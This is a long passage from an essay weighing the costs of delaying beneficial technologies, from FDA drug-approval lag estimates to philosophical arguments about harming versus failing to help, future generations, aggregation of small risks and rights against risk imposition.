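Mulligan applied Peltzman's reasoning to the pandemic. He assumed a six-month delay in vaccination, 500,000 American deaths a year from COVID-19, and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, which implies 225,000 additional deaths. He valued each life at only $2.1 million, because people who died of COVID-19 had on average about a fifth as many healthy years ahead of them as the general population, and put the total loss at $470 billion.

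He recognised that vaccinated people go out more, which cancels some of the protection. In a second calculation, he assumed deaths would fall by between a third and two-thirds, and added the value of reopening the economy. The cost of the delay then rose to between $0.7 trillion and $2.1 trillion, most of it from lost economic activity. He also argues that delay pushes people towards substitutes that require no testing. Americans could buy a thermometer to check for a COVID-19 fever while the FDA was still holding back more accurate tests.

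The six months are an assumption, however, and it matters what would have happened in them. Moderna made its first batch of vaccine for trials by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Companies and researchers spent most of the intervening months testing it. In February nobody knew that it would work, let alone prevent 90% of deaths. To attribute all those months to regulation, we would have to imagine the government vaccinating the country with an untested product.

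Supply was limited too. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses in a country of about 330 million people. Mulligan replies that a late approval delays every later stage, including production. But the government had paid companies to start production before approval, so an earlier decision would probably have saved less time than he supposes. His figures do show how much a month is worth once a vaccine works and doses are ready.

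### How strict should a trial be?

The FDA can also save time by asking for less evidence. In a standard trial, a drug passes if a useless drug would produce a result at least as good no more than 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether one threshold makes sense for all diseases. They looked for the threshold and trial size that would minimize the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

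They scored each disease for severity, from 0 to 1, using deaths and disability among people who had it. They gave the side effects of a useless drug a score of 0.07, whatever the drug. The first version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, contains these results:

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
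| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version gives an optimal threshold of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% threshold is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for less deadly ones.

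If half of 100 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, as the model assumes, conventional trials with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would approve 45 effective drugs and about one useless one. Trials using the model's recommended design would approve 49 effective drugs and 14 useless ones. The authors count this as an improvement because they treat missing an effective drug as ten times worse for each patient than approving a useless one.

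If only one drug in five works, the same rule would approve about 20 effective drugs and 22 useless ones, and doctors would have trouble telling them apart. The model also counts the full burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, although most new drugs for pancreatic cancer offer far less than a cure. However, it assumes that every useless drug has harmful side effects, which favors stricter approval.

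In practice, the FDA's standard has also often been stricter than 2.5%. Wardell complained in 1979 that the agency read the law as requiring at least two successful trials. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at 2.5%, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Even the model's threshold for prostate cancer is more lenient than the two-trial rule.

The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for some serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, for example, a company can sell a drug because it shrinks tumours and find out later whether patients live longer. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown a clinical benefit in 20 of them. Some of the other 26 may yet prove useful, but patients had spent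 years taking those drugs and risking side effects without knowing whether the drugs helped.

American policy has since moved further towards faster approval. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from ten or twelve months to one or two. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would replace two as the default. The agency has also drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the draft's treatment of that earlier knowledge as information from before the study rather than personal belief. Such methods could replace the even odds in the model above with better-founded ones, provided companies don't choose only the earlier evidence that suits them.

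### Totals in the millions

One can easily produce a much larger death toll than any of these. Peltzman's estimate implies 25 fewer new drugs a year, or 1,500 over sixty years. If each of those drugs would have saved 1,000 lives a year for ten years, 15 million people have died because of the 1962 law.

Every step of that calculation depends on what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. It assumes that the law caused the whole fall in new drugs for sixty years, and that the missing drugs would have been as good as important ones that did arrive. But companies facing higher costs are more likely to abandon their least promising drugs. Mulligan acknowledges that it is hard to know even which diseases the missing drugs would have treated. Many would have competed for the same patients, and two drugs can't both be credited with saving a person from the same stroke. The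 total also leaves out the people the missing drugs would have harmed.

An estimate is more believable when it starts with a drug that exists, a trial that shows what it does and a known number of months' delay. On that basis, cutting the review of a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year from ten months to two would save about 670 lives. The faster review would be worthwhile unless it added about a 1 in 15 chance of a disaster that killed 10,000 people. For a drug that saves 50 lives a year, the gain is about 33 lives, and a 1 in 300 added chance of the same disaster would cancel it.

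The evidence suggests that in the United States between 1962 and the late 1980s, delay caused more deaths than caution prevented. The low end of Gieringer's range, about 2,000 deaths a year, is easier to defend than the high end of 12,000, given how slowly doctors adopted the drugs that most affect his figures. Reviews are now much shorter, so speeding them up further would save less time. The case for doing so is strongest for deadly diseases with no good treatment, once a trial has shown that a drug works. For mild diseases that doctors can already treat, a few months' delay causes few deaths, and even a small added risk of serious harm can outweigh the benefit of faster approval.

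## Does delay wrong the people who would have benefited?

A patient who dies waiting for a drug loses as much as a patient whom a drug kills, so the studies of drug lag reasonably count both deaths in the same total. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and the size of the loss cannot explain why. If a government that delays a useful technology merely fails to help the people who die waiting, they may have no complaint against it. If the delay counts as harming them, their complaint is about as strong as that of someone the technology would have killed. Whether delay wrongs people may also depend on whether they are already alive, because a government's choice can affect who is born.

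### Harming, failing to help and blocking a rescue

In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot wrote that there is surely something wrong with people in rich countries for letting others starve abroad, but that sending the hungry poisoned food would be morally quite different. On her later account, people harm someone when they start or sustain the chain of events that injures that person, and fail to help when they let a chain already under way continue. Foot thought the difference mattered because our right to be free from others' interference is usually stronger than our right to their goods or services.

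By this test, a government that declines to fund research into a disease fails to help the people who have it. A drug regulator's position is less clear when it threatens to penalize a company for selling a medicine that a patient wants to buy. The disease kills the patient, but the regulator has prevented the company from supplying the medicine that would have stopped it.

Jeff McMahan examined cases like this in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993). Someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away. The enemy only removes an obstacle between the jumper and the ground, yet McMahan thinks, as nearly everyone would, that the enemy kills the jumper. Suppose instead that the firefighter sees two more people jump from another window and moves the net to catch them. The first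 jumper dies in the same way, but the firefighter seems only to have let that person die. McMahan thinks it matters who provided the help, and whether it was already complete or still depended on the person who withdrew it.

A regulator who delays a medicine looks more like the enemy who removes someone else's net than the firefighter who removes his own, because the regulator doesn't supply the medicine. It is a weak excuse that the drug is unapproved, like a net nobody has finished putting up. Someone who holds back a swimmer about to rescue a drowning child does the child a terrible wrong, even if the swimmer has not yet entered the water and owes the child nothing.

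Regulators have a better excuse, because they hold a drug back when they suspect that it, like a rotten net, will fail the people who rely on it. A bystander who stops a firefighter from using a rotten net may help the jumper if a ladder is on its way. If there is no ladder, a jumper who knows the net may fail would probably still prefer it to no net at all.

### A right to take the drug

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, thinks the patient should decide. In her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) she compares two people with diabetes. Debbie wants to try diet and exercise, but her doctor advises insulin. Danny wants insulin, but his doctor advises diet and exercise. Even if both choices are equally risky, the law forbids Debbie's doctor to inject her against her will but stops Danny from getting insulin without a prescription.

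Flanigan's argument starts from informed consent, the rule that doctors may not treat competent adults without their agreement. She gives three reasons for the rule:

- Patients do better on the whole when they can trust doctors not to override them.
- Doctors know more about medicine, but patients know more about how a treatment fits into the rest of their lives.
- People have rights over their own bodies, even when they choose badly.

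She argues that each of these reasons also supports letting patients take drugs that a doctor or regulator advises against. Whether a drug's benefits are worth its side effects is a value judgement that no trial can settle for everyone. Dying patients also have a right to try to preserve their own lives. In *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017), she adds that people can consent to taking a dangerous drug but not to a policy that makes them suffer or die while they wait.

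Flanigan would let the FDA and its European counterpart keep testing drugs and publishing advice. But according to *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, she would abolish compulsory testing before sale, compulsory prescriptions and bans on recreational drugs. She even writes in her book that regulators "wrongfully kill patients by withholding access to investigational drugs", a line Teira quotes in his 2018 review of the book, *Pharmaceutical Freedom*.

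Debbie's and Danny's cases may be less similar than they look, because Debbie wants the doctor to leave her body alone, while Danny wants somebody to give him a drug. Flanigan replies that Danny asks only that the state not threaten a willing seller, and she doesn't claim that anyone must provide the drug cheaply. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, she points out that a law punishing doctors for performing abortions would restrict women's rights even if it never threatened the women themselves. She thinks a law against selling a drug restricts patients' rights in the same way.

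This is a good reply for a drug that exists and that someone wants to sell. It is harder to extend to drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive. Flanigan counts those losses too, but in those cases the regulator isn't stopping a willing seller from supplying a particular patient.

Teira objects that the argument relies on informed patients, and patients get much of their information from the trials that regulators demand. If companies could sell first and test later, buyers would often have only the seller's claims about what a drug does. Flanigan trusts the courts to punish lies, but Teira doubts that a court could identify a lie without an agreed standard of evidence. He notes that in the 1930s, honest British manufacturers asked for regulation because rivals were using sham tests to sell fakes, and fraud was hard to prove.

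In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, his review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly is more sympathetic but questions the charge of killing. He points out that under any set of rules, some people die who would have lived under different rules, and others live who would have died. Building codes and traffic laws "kill" people in this sense. If nearly everyone had reason beforehand to accept the rules, it is odd to call the officials who enforce them killers. This defence works better for reasonable delays to ordinary drugs than for a ban on a dying patient's last option, since that patient may have had no reason to accept such a ban.

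### When the rescue endangers bystanders

Flanigan's argument is strongest when the patient bears all the risk. She makes exceptions for antibiotics and vaccines. People who take antibiotics carelessly help resistant bacteria spread, and people who refuse vaccines can infect others. According to Anomaly, she supports regulation where people would otherwise predictably inflict serious harm on others who haven't consented. He compares carrying a deadly infection to firing bullets into the air in central London on New Year's Eve.

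These exceptions are difficult to keep narrow. The bioethicist Alison Bateman-House, replying to Flanigan in the same issue of Cato Unbound, notes that health authorities can confine tuberculosis patients who seem unlikely to finish their treatment. She also describes how American states restricted an ordinary allergy medicine because some buyers were using it to make methamphetamine. *It Only Affects Me* argues that Flanigan's reasons for regulating antibiotics would justify regulating many other drugs, including varenicline, which helps people stop smoking.

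In the invented case from the earlier sections, the risk falls entirely on a million people who gain nothing. The 40 people whom the technology may save can accept any danger to themselves, but they can't consent for the million. A government that refuses the policy does block a rescue, but the rescue would kill about ten of the million.

Foot described a similar rescue in *Killing and Letting Die*. Rescuers in a jeep are racing to save five people from the tide when they find someone trapped on a narrow road. They can reach the five only by driving over that person. Foot thinks they must stop, although they could rightly have driven past someone who merely needed their help. If a police officer stopped the jeep, the five would have no complaint against the officer.

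The jeep is certain to kill, however, whereas each of the million faces only a small risk. Ambulances also endanger people in the street, and hardly anyone thinks the police should stop them. An ambulance service kills very few people compared with the number it saves, and almost anyone it endangers may need it one day. The invented technology would kill one person for every two it was expected to save, and its victims would have no chance of being saved by it. A town would close an ambulance service that had the same record. The more a technology resembles an ordinary ambulance service in these respects, the stronger the complaint of patients who go without it because of a delay.

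### Is a delayed cure a harm?

The same question came up in 2026 in the comments under Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI that far surpasses human abilities. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of an AI company, wrote that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He said that if someone stopped the development of a cancer cure and he then died of the disease, that person would have harmed him, even if they preferred to call it a "foregone benefit".

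One critic accepted the cancer example provided that developing the cure did no serious damage to anyone else, but added that the disagreement over AI was about whether its development met that condition. Barnett granted that his argument depended largely on the risk being low.

Another critic denied that the delay would harm patients. A patient can sue the factory whose fumes caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency that turned down a grant application. According to this critic, people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for it.

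Barnett answered that forcibly preventing progress is different from declining to contribute to it. He argued that a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving your life harms you, and that a government that forces AI companies to slow down does the same. The critic replied that force was irrelevant. A surgeon who walks out during an operation harms the patient without using force, while someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, not the patients the scientist might have helped.

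Whether we call delay a harm or a failure to help matters because, as the critic said, a policy that harms people has to meet a higher standard than one that fails to prevent harm. If delay is only a failure to help, people who want to take the risk have to justify the deaths it will cause. Calling delay a harm means that both choices harm someone, which makes comparing the total harm from each much more tempting.

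Neither side's legal examples settle this. The person who holds the swimmer back wrongs the drowning child even though the child has no right to the swimmer's help, so patients could be wronged by a delay even if they have no right to the results of research. But the gunman interrupts an operation that would probably have worked, on a particular patient, whereas nobody knows which cures faster AI would find, when it would find them or whom they would reach. Patients have a much stronger complaint against someone who forces a scientist out a week before a cure is ready, knowing that it is nearly ready, than against someone who does so twenty years earlier for unrelated reasons.

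On this view, a patient waiting for a drug that has already passed its trials has a serious complaint against needless delay, and a stronger one than people who might benefit from unknown future cures. Both complaints depend on the rescue being reasonably safe for others, so the critic's question about side effects is the more important objection.

### People who are not yet born

Suppose a regulator delays a fertility treatment by ten years, and a couple who would have used it never have children. The couple have lost something important, but the child they would have had has lost nothing, because that child will never exist. Similarly, if a technology would allow many more people to be born, refusing it does not leave those people worse off, and it is hard to see who could complain on their behalf.

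People who do live in the future seem to have a stronger complaint, but the non-identity problem may undermine their complaints too. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous, imagined a community choosing between a safe energy policy and one that gives people a slightly higher standard of living for the next century but leaves buried nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years. The community chooses the second policy. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people get a disease that kills them at about 40.

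The community's choice did not make the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been, though they appear to have an obvious complaint. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they start families. After several centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy, and the victims' lives, though short, are worth living.

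The same reasoning applies to missed benefits. Suppose a government rejects a technology, and two hundred years later people die of a disease it would have cured. If the government had accepted it, other people would have been born in their place. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, neither the harm to the radiation victims nor the deaths of these patients is a reason to have chosen differently.

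The problem develops over time, so it mainly affects appeals to people who will live centuries from now. In the invented case, the benefit arrives in twenty years. Unless the technology treats a childhood disease, most of the 40 are probably already alive and can complain about delay in the ordinary way.

### Kumar's answer

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that burying the waste wrongs the people who later live near it. As a contractualist, he asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the choice. In his version of contractualism, objections come from standpoints rather than named individuals. A standpoint is a general description of someone's situation and the reasons that people in that situation usually have. One example is "a person who will live in the distant future", and anyone who fits that description has a strong reason not to want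 a disease that kills at 40.

Kumar supports this by arguing that risk depends on the evidence available when people choose. In Kumar's example, doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child, and it may turn out that this child's genes never carried the danger. Kumar thinks they still put their child at risk, because the evidence they had applied to any child they might have. People who bury nuclear waste put future people at risk in the same sense, without knowing who those people will be.

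Parfit had already objected to answers of this type that someone who owes their existence to a choice may be glad of it and willing to waive any right it violated. Kumar replies that people who cannot regret a choice can still blame those who made it. The victims may be glad to be alive and still think that the community showed too little concern for whoever would come later.

This reply depends on leaving the benefit of existing out of the standpoint, and Kumar acknowledges that this is an assumption. Anyone who thinks that existence compensates the victims for their early deaths will reject it. But without it, we would have to say that a community may do almost anything to its distant descendants, as long as their lives are still worth living and its choice affects who they are. Most people would find that harder to believe than Kumar's assumption.

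Kumar writes about dangers to future people, but his method also implies that they have a claim to benefits. Someone who will be ill in two hundred years has a reason to want people today to develop a cure. That claim competes with the objections of the people the work would endanger, and only people who will actually live have it. Kumar says that if nobody turned out to be alive in the distant future, burying the waste would still have been wrong but would have wronged no one.

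### Small chances for very many people

Kumar discounts each person's objection by how unlikely the harm is. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the philosopher Emma Curran shows how much difference this can make. She grants that future people have claims as good as anyone else's and sets the non-identity problem aside. She criticizes longtermism, the view that we often have most reason to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Longtermists argue that so many people may one day live, at least 100 trillion on one cautious estimate, that even a tiny improvement in their chances outweighs nearly anything we could do for people now.

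Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who has enough money for one of two projects. He can pay to treat ten patients who will almost certainly recover if treated and will die otherwise. Or he can fund AI safety research that protects a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a 1 in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance. In expectation it saves 50 lives, about 40 more than the treatment.

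If we judge ex ante, by each person's prospects, the treatment gives a patient nearly a whole life, while the research gives a citizen a 5 in 10 million chance of one. The patient's claim is about two million times as strong, so anyone who compares claims one at a time must choose the patients.

Limited aggregation, which adds up smaller claims if they are close enough in size to the larger one, does not justify the research under a test that Curran draws from the work of Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller claim counts against a larger one only if you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller loss yourself to spare someone else the larger. In her example, a man sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. He runs a very small risk of being hit if he crosses, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. Tiny risks of death, however many people face them, therefore don't count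 against near-certain death.

The ex post view, which looks at the harms people end up suffering, sometimes favours the research. If the 100 million faced separate risks, as they might from a disease, about 50 of them would die because the research was not done. Arthur could tell the ten patients that saving them would mean that 50 other people die. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million or none of them, and Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints of death and discounts each by 99.99995%, which leaves them as weak as before.

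A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of an earlier version of the paper, asked why the ex post view should consider chances at all, since the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. The reply was that Arthur needs guidance before he knows which will happen. Without discounting harms for their improbability, it would be wrong for him to cure someone's terrible migraine if there were a 1 in 100 billion chance that doing so would kill a bystander.

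A more technical reply is that Arthur should discount for probability later. He could first ask whether the complaints are similar in kind, which they are when both concern death, then add them up, and only then discount them. This order would favor the research. Curran responds with the example of a new flight path over a remote island that has one inhabitant. The route would save a great many passengers time but carry a minute risk that a plane will fall on the islander. If we compare the harms before discounting, inconvenience can never count against death, so we could never open the route.

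The objection that troubles Curran most concerns natural disasters. Her chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a city of ten million under a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone. The government can pay engineers to protect the city or spend the money on saving one dying man, Donald. Her reasoning favours Donald, although protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and she admits that this is hard to accept. She responds by judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that guards against many volcanoes, floods and earthquakes can reasonably expect to save somebody eventually, even if each project on its own probably won't.

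Longtermists could also treat many decisions as one programme, but this would help their case less. A hundred projects like Arthur's would together cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 20,000, so they would still almost certainly save no one. The conclusion would also depend on how many decisions we group together, and it isn't obvious who should decide that.

Curran leaves open whether her argument counts against longtermism or against theories that restrict aggregation. She thinks a plausible theory should forbid letting a man die under a train to spare any number of passengers a delay, and should at least permit work on catastrophic risks. She suspects that no theory can consistently meet both conditions. Someone willing to add up all claims, large and small, can reject her starting point and fund the research.

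Her argument has much less force in the invented case, because an even chance of saving 40 people is not tiny. Ex post, refusing the policy leaves 40 complaints of death, each discounted by only half. Ex ante, each claim is weaker the more people share the chance. If the 40 come from a million future patients, each patient gains a 2 in 100,000 chance of being saved, twice what each risk-bearer stands to lose, but if they come from 100 million, each gains a 1 in 5 million chance, a fiftieth of the risk-bearer's loss.

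When the chances are tiny, the argument counts against appeals to future people on both sides of a debate about risk. Some say we should accept danger now because a technology will enrich trillions of future lives, while others say we should avoid it because a catastrophe would prevent those lives. In both cases, one decision today usually makes very little difference to any one future person's prospects. Advocates of caution face a further problem if the catastrophe is extinction, because the people it prevents will never exist to have a complaint.

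In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also rejects appeals to the far future, but for a different reason. He says that if every potential person counts, the more than 10^23 of them will always outweigh the living, whose interests become negligible. He bases his case for accelerating AI mainly on benefits to people alive today. Curran's reasoning doesn't automatically favour the living, however. The 100 million people in her example are already alive, but their claims are weak because the research changes their chances so little.

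If slowing AI lowered each living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, each would have a claim 20,000 times as strong as those in her example. The same would be true if speeding up AI raised each person's chance of surviving a disease by one point. Her argument gives no reason to dismiss either claim, so the two sides would have to argue about which estimate is right.

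Arthur also has an easier choice than a government that adopts the invented policy. He is deciding whom to help, and he endangers nobody either way. The government would be helping some people by exposing a million others to a danger they would not otherwise face. If harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them, the future patients would need stronger claims than the million people put at risk.

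## Do people have a right not to be put at risk without their consent?

Each of the million people in the invented case could object that the government is risking their life for the sake of strangers, even if they accept that the policy is expected to save more lives than it takes. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save two others, and most people would explain this by saying that the patient has a right not to be killed, even when killing them would save more lives. If people have a similar right not to be put at risk, the government can't answer the objection by saying that the policy is expected to save 20 lives and cause 10 deaths. But nearly everything people do has some chance of hurting someone, so a right against risk is much harder to define than a right against harm.

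### Nozick's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick ran into this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state on the basis of individual rights. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary around them, which others may cross with that person's consent. He then asks why people shouldn't also be allowed to cross it without consent if they pay full compensation afterwards.

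One of Nozick's answers is that a system that allowed assaults as long as the attacker paid compensation would frighten everyone. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think that person lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month afraid. Nobody would compensate the people who worried but never got hurt. Nozick adds that such a system would use people as means, and that money may not make up for some injuries. Yet he doesn't want to forbid every boundary crossing without consent, because sometimes nobody can find out beforehand who the victim will be, or asking would cost more than even a very useful act is worth.

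The argument from fear doesn't cover small risks, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may frighten nobody. Nozick considers a cutoff at which an act violates your rights if its expected harm to you reaches some fixed amount. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cutoff could be no more than a penny. If we value an expected death at $14.2 million, as American transport officials do, a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of death reaches that cutoff. The risk to each of the million is about 14,000 times higher, but a great many ordinary risks also exceed the cutoff. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to set one.

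He describes three things that people could do about a risky act:

- forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if nobody gets hurt
- allow it, provided that whoever does it compensates the people it actually harms
- allow it, provided that whoever does it compensates everyone it endangers

In the invented case, the first option stops the technology, the second pays the estates of about ten people, and the third pays a million people. The second is much easier to run, but the victims don't live to receive the money. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to this payment while they are alive. If the payment were $14.2 million, a company would give each of the million at most $142 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting it. Everyone would then get something for the risk, but Nozick recognises that the ten who died would still have lost far more than they received.

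Forbidding risky acts can also harm people. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and a ban would make that person's life much harder. Nozick is drawn to the idea that the people made safer by the ban should compensate the driver, but he doesn't think you owe anything to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you.

### The problem of paralysis

If every imposed risk violates a right, and nobody may ever violate a right, then nobody may drive or cook. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses the example of making toast. There is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster might start a fire that kills the neighbour, but the neighbour plainly has no right against your making toast.

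In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm examines two ways to avoid paralysis. One is to hold that a risk violates rights only above some threshold. The other is to hold that people may sometimes infringe the right if they compensate those affected. Holm argues that both face serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can give a good account of the threshold. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), Steigleder looks for principles that also take account of the rights of people who impose risks. This is reasonable, since a rule against all risk would leave nobody free to do anything, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a developer's freedom against a 1 in 100,000 chance of someone else's death.

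### A threshold for each act

If only risks above some threshold required consent, people could still make toast. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as legal speed limits and drinking ages are. The more serious problem is that a threshold applies to only one person and one act at a time.

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance. If people have a right only against risks above a threshold between these two figures, using the pond violates the neighbour's rights, but using the river violates nobody's. Yet using the river would kill one person on average, and if the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies.

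The invented policy has the same problem. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it violates the rights of a million people. But if the developer spreads the exposure over ten million people, perhaps by building a taller chimney, each faces a risk of only 1 in a million. The policy then violates no one's rights, though it still kills ten people on average. The threshold therefore protects people poorly against pollution, because a polluter can meet it by endangering more of them.

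Small risks also add up. Suppose a hundred developers each expose the same million people to a risk of death just under 1 in 100,000. Each person then faces a chance of death of nearly 1 in 1,000, and about 1,000 people will die, although no developer has crossed the threshold. Nozick saw that many acts might together create a danger that none of them creates alone. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which to allow. His example is allowing mines and trains while forbidding a game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous, because the game isn't valuable enough. But choosing this way means judging acts by their value, which a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

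We could instead limit the total risk that each person bears. But then the first ninety developers might violate no one's rights, while the next one, with an identical technology, violates the rights of a million people by pushing them over the limit. Developers would have a good reason to hurry, even though the people at risk would have no reason to care who went first.

Smith thinks the mistake is to measure risk only by probability. Suppose a man loads one bullet into one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at someone's head for fun. The chance of death might be well below any sensible threshold, yet bystanders could rightly use force to stop him. Smith argues that the victim's death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, by contrast, we would look for an explanation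 such as faulty wiring or a missing alarm. He thinks people have a right against acts that could harm them in the normal course of events, however unlikely the harm.

Whether the invented policy violates rights would then depend on how the technology kills. If it gives off a chemical in amounts that vary from day to day, and the largest ordinary doses are fatal, it violates the rights of all million people. If it kills only when a valve, an alarm and a backup system all fail, it may violate no one's rights, even though the expected number of deaths is still ten. Smith accepts a similar result in the river case. If a high fence and penalties for trespass normally keep people away from the water, dumping the chemical there may violate nobody's rights, even if the chance of a death is still 63%. He suggests that anyone who finds this unacceptable should look for an objection outside individual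 rights.

His account distinguishes making toast from playing Russian roulette better than a probability threshold does. But it would be strange to tell the million people put at risk that the government has respected their rights because each of the ten deaths it expects will need an explanation of what went wrong.

### A right that others may sometimes infringe

Another way to avoid prohibiting almost every action is to say that people have a right only against unreasonable risks. This permits making toast and forbids playing Russian roulette with someone else's life, but only because we already judge the first risk reasonable and the second unreasonable.

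McCarthy uses an example to show what is wrong with this kind of answer. A man suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to save his life, and his neighbour, who has plenty, is away on holiday. The man may take what he needs. If we say that the neighbour only had a right against wrongful taking, we have not explained when taking is wrong, and we have trouble explaining why the man should compensate the neighbour later. It makes more sense to say that the man justifiably infringed the neighbour's right.

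McCarthy takes this reasoning from Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose book *The Realm of Rights* (1990) has a chapter on such trade-offs. According to McCarthy, Thomson does not extend the reasoning to risk, partly because driving past someone would then infringe that person's rights, which seems too grand a description of something so minor. McCarthy, however, thinks we have a right against every risk of harm, however slight, and that others may infringe it if the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on us.

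He measures the burden by the expected harm. A tiny burden needs only a little good to justify it, so people may go for a drive. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to a very high dose of radiation would normally be wrong no matter how much good it did.

Smith replies that this makes rights too weak, since a right hardly protects someone if a wish for toast instead of bread can outweigh it. McCarthy anticipates the complaint and suspects that it is left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks people might treat small risks to many people more seriously if they recognised that each risk infringes a right.

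In the invented case, McCarthy's view implies that the government infringes a million rights, but it isn't clear whether the government is justified. The good, 20 expected lives, is two million times as great as the burden on any one person. But McCarthy provisionally thinks that rights add up, which is how he explains why pouring the chemical into the river is wrong. If they do, the comparison is 20 expected lives against 10. He says the good must be greater than the burden, "probably much greater", but gives no figure, so twice as great may or may not be enough.

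Following Thomson, he also suggests that at least one person may have to gain more than a right-holder loses. Since he judges acts by their expected results, this presumably compares each person's expected gain or loss. The policy then passes if the 40 come from a million future patients, but fails if they come from 100 million, because each patient's expected gain would be smaller than a risk-bearer's expected loss.

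McCarthy has shown that a right against being put at risk need not make ordinary life impossible. He does this by treating the right as one consideration to be weighed against others, but people who believe in rights often value them because they limit this kind of weighing.

### Losing safe options

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone still seems to have wronged the people he nearly hit, even if none of them noticed. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains this by comparing a risk to a trap. According to Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* (2017) on the law website Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks a trap takes away the option of stepping where it lies, whether or not anyone steps there. People need a range of safe options to run their own lives, so a risk can set them back even if they never find out.

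If this is right, the government can't say that its policy leaves the 999,990 or so survivors no worse off. Suppose the technology makes a stretch of river slightly dangerous. Everyone nearby loses the option of swimming there in complete safety. But a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would hardly put most people off swimming, so this loss seems small, and much less serious than the ten deaths.

Simons doubts that lost options explain what is wrong with risk. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any moment. Nothing the patient does will change the chance of this, so none of the patient's options has become less safe than the others, yet the surgeon has done something terrible. In another example, someone sitting in a chair intends to stay there. A gunman fires a shot that will kill the person only if they sit still, which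 closes one option. A device that kills the person if they move at all would close every option except sitting still. The device is worse if we count the options closed, but the shot is much more likely to kill.

The invented technology could easily be like the sponge. If it puts something into the air that everyone breathes, the million can't avoid the danger by choosing differently, and they would object because they might die.

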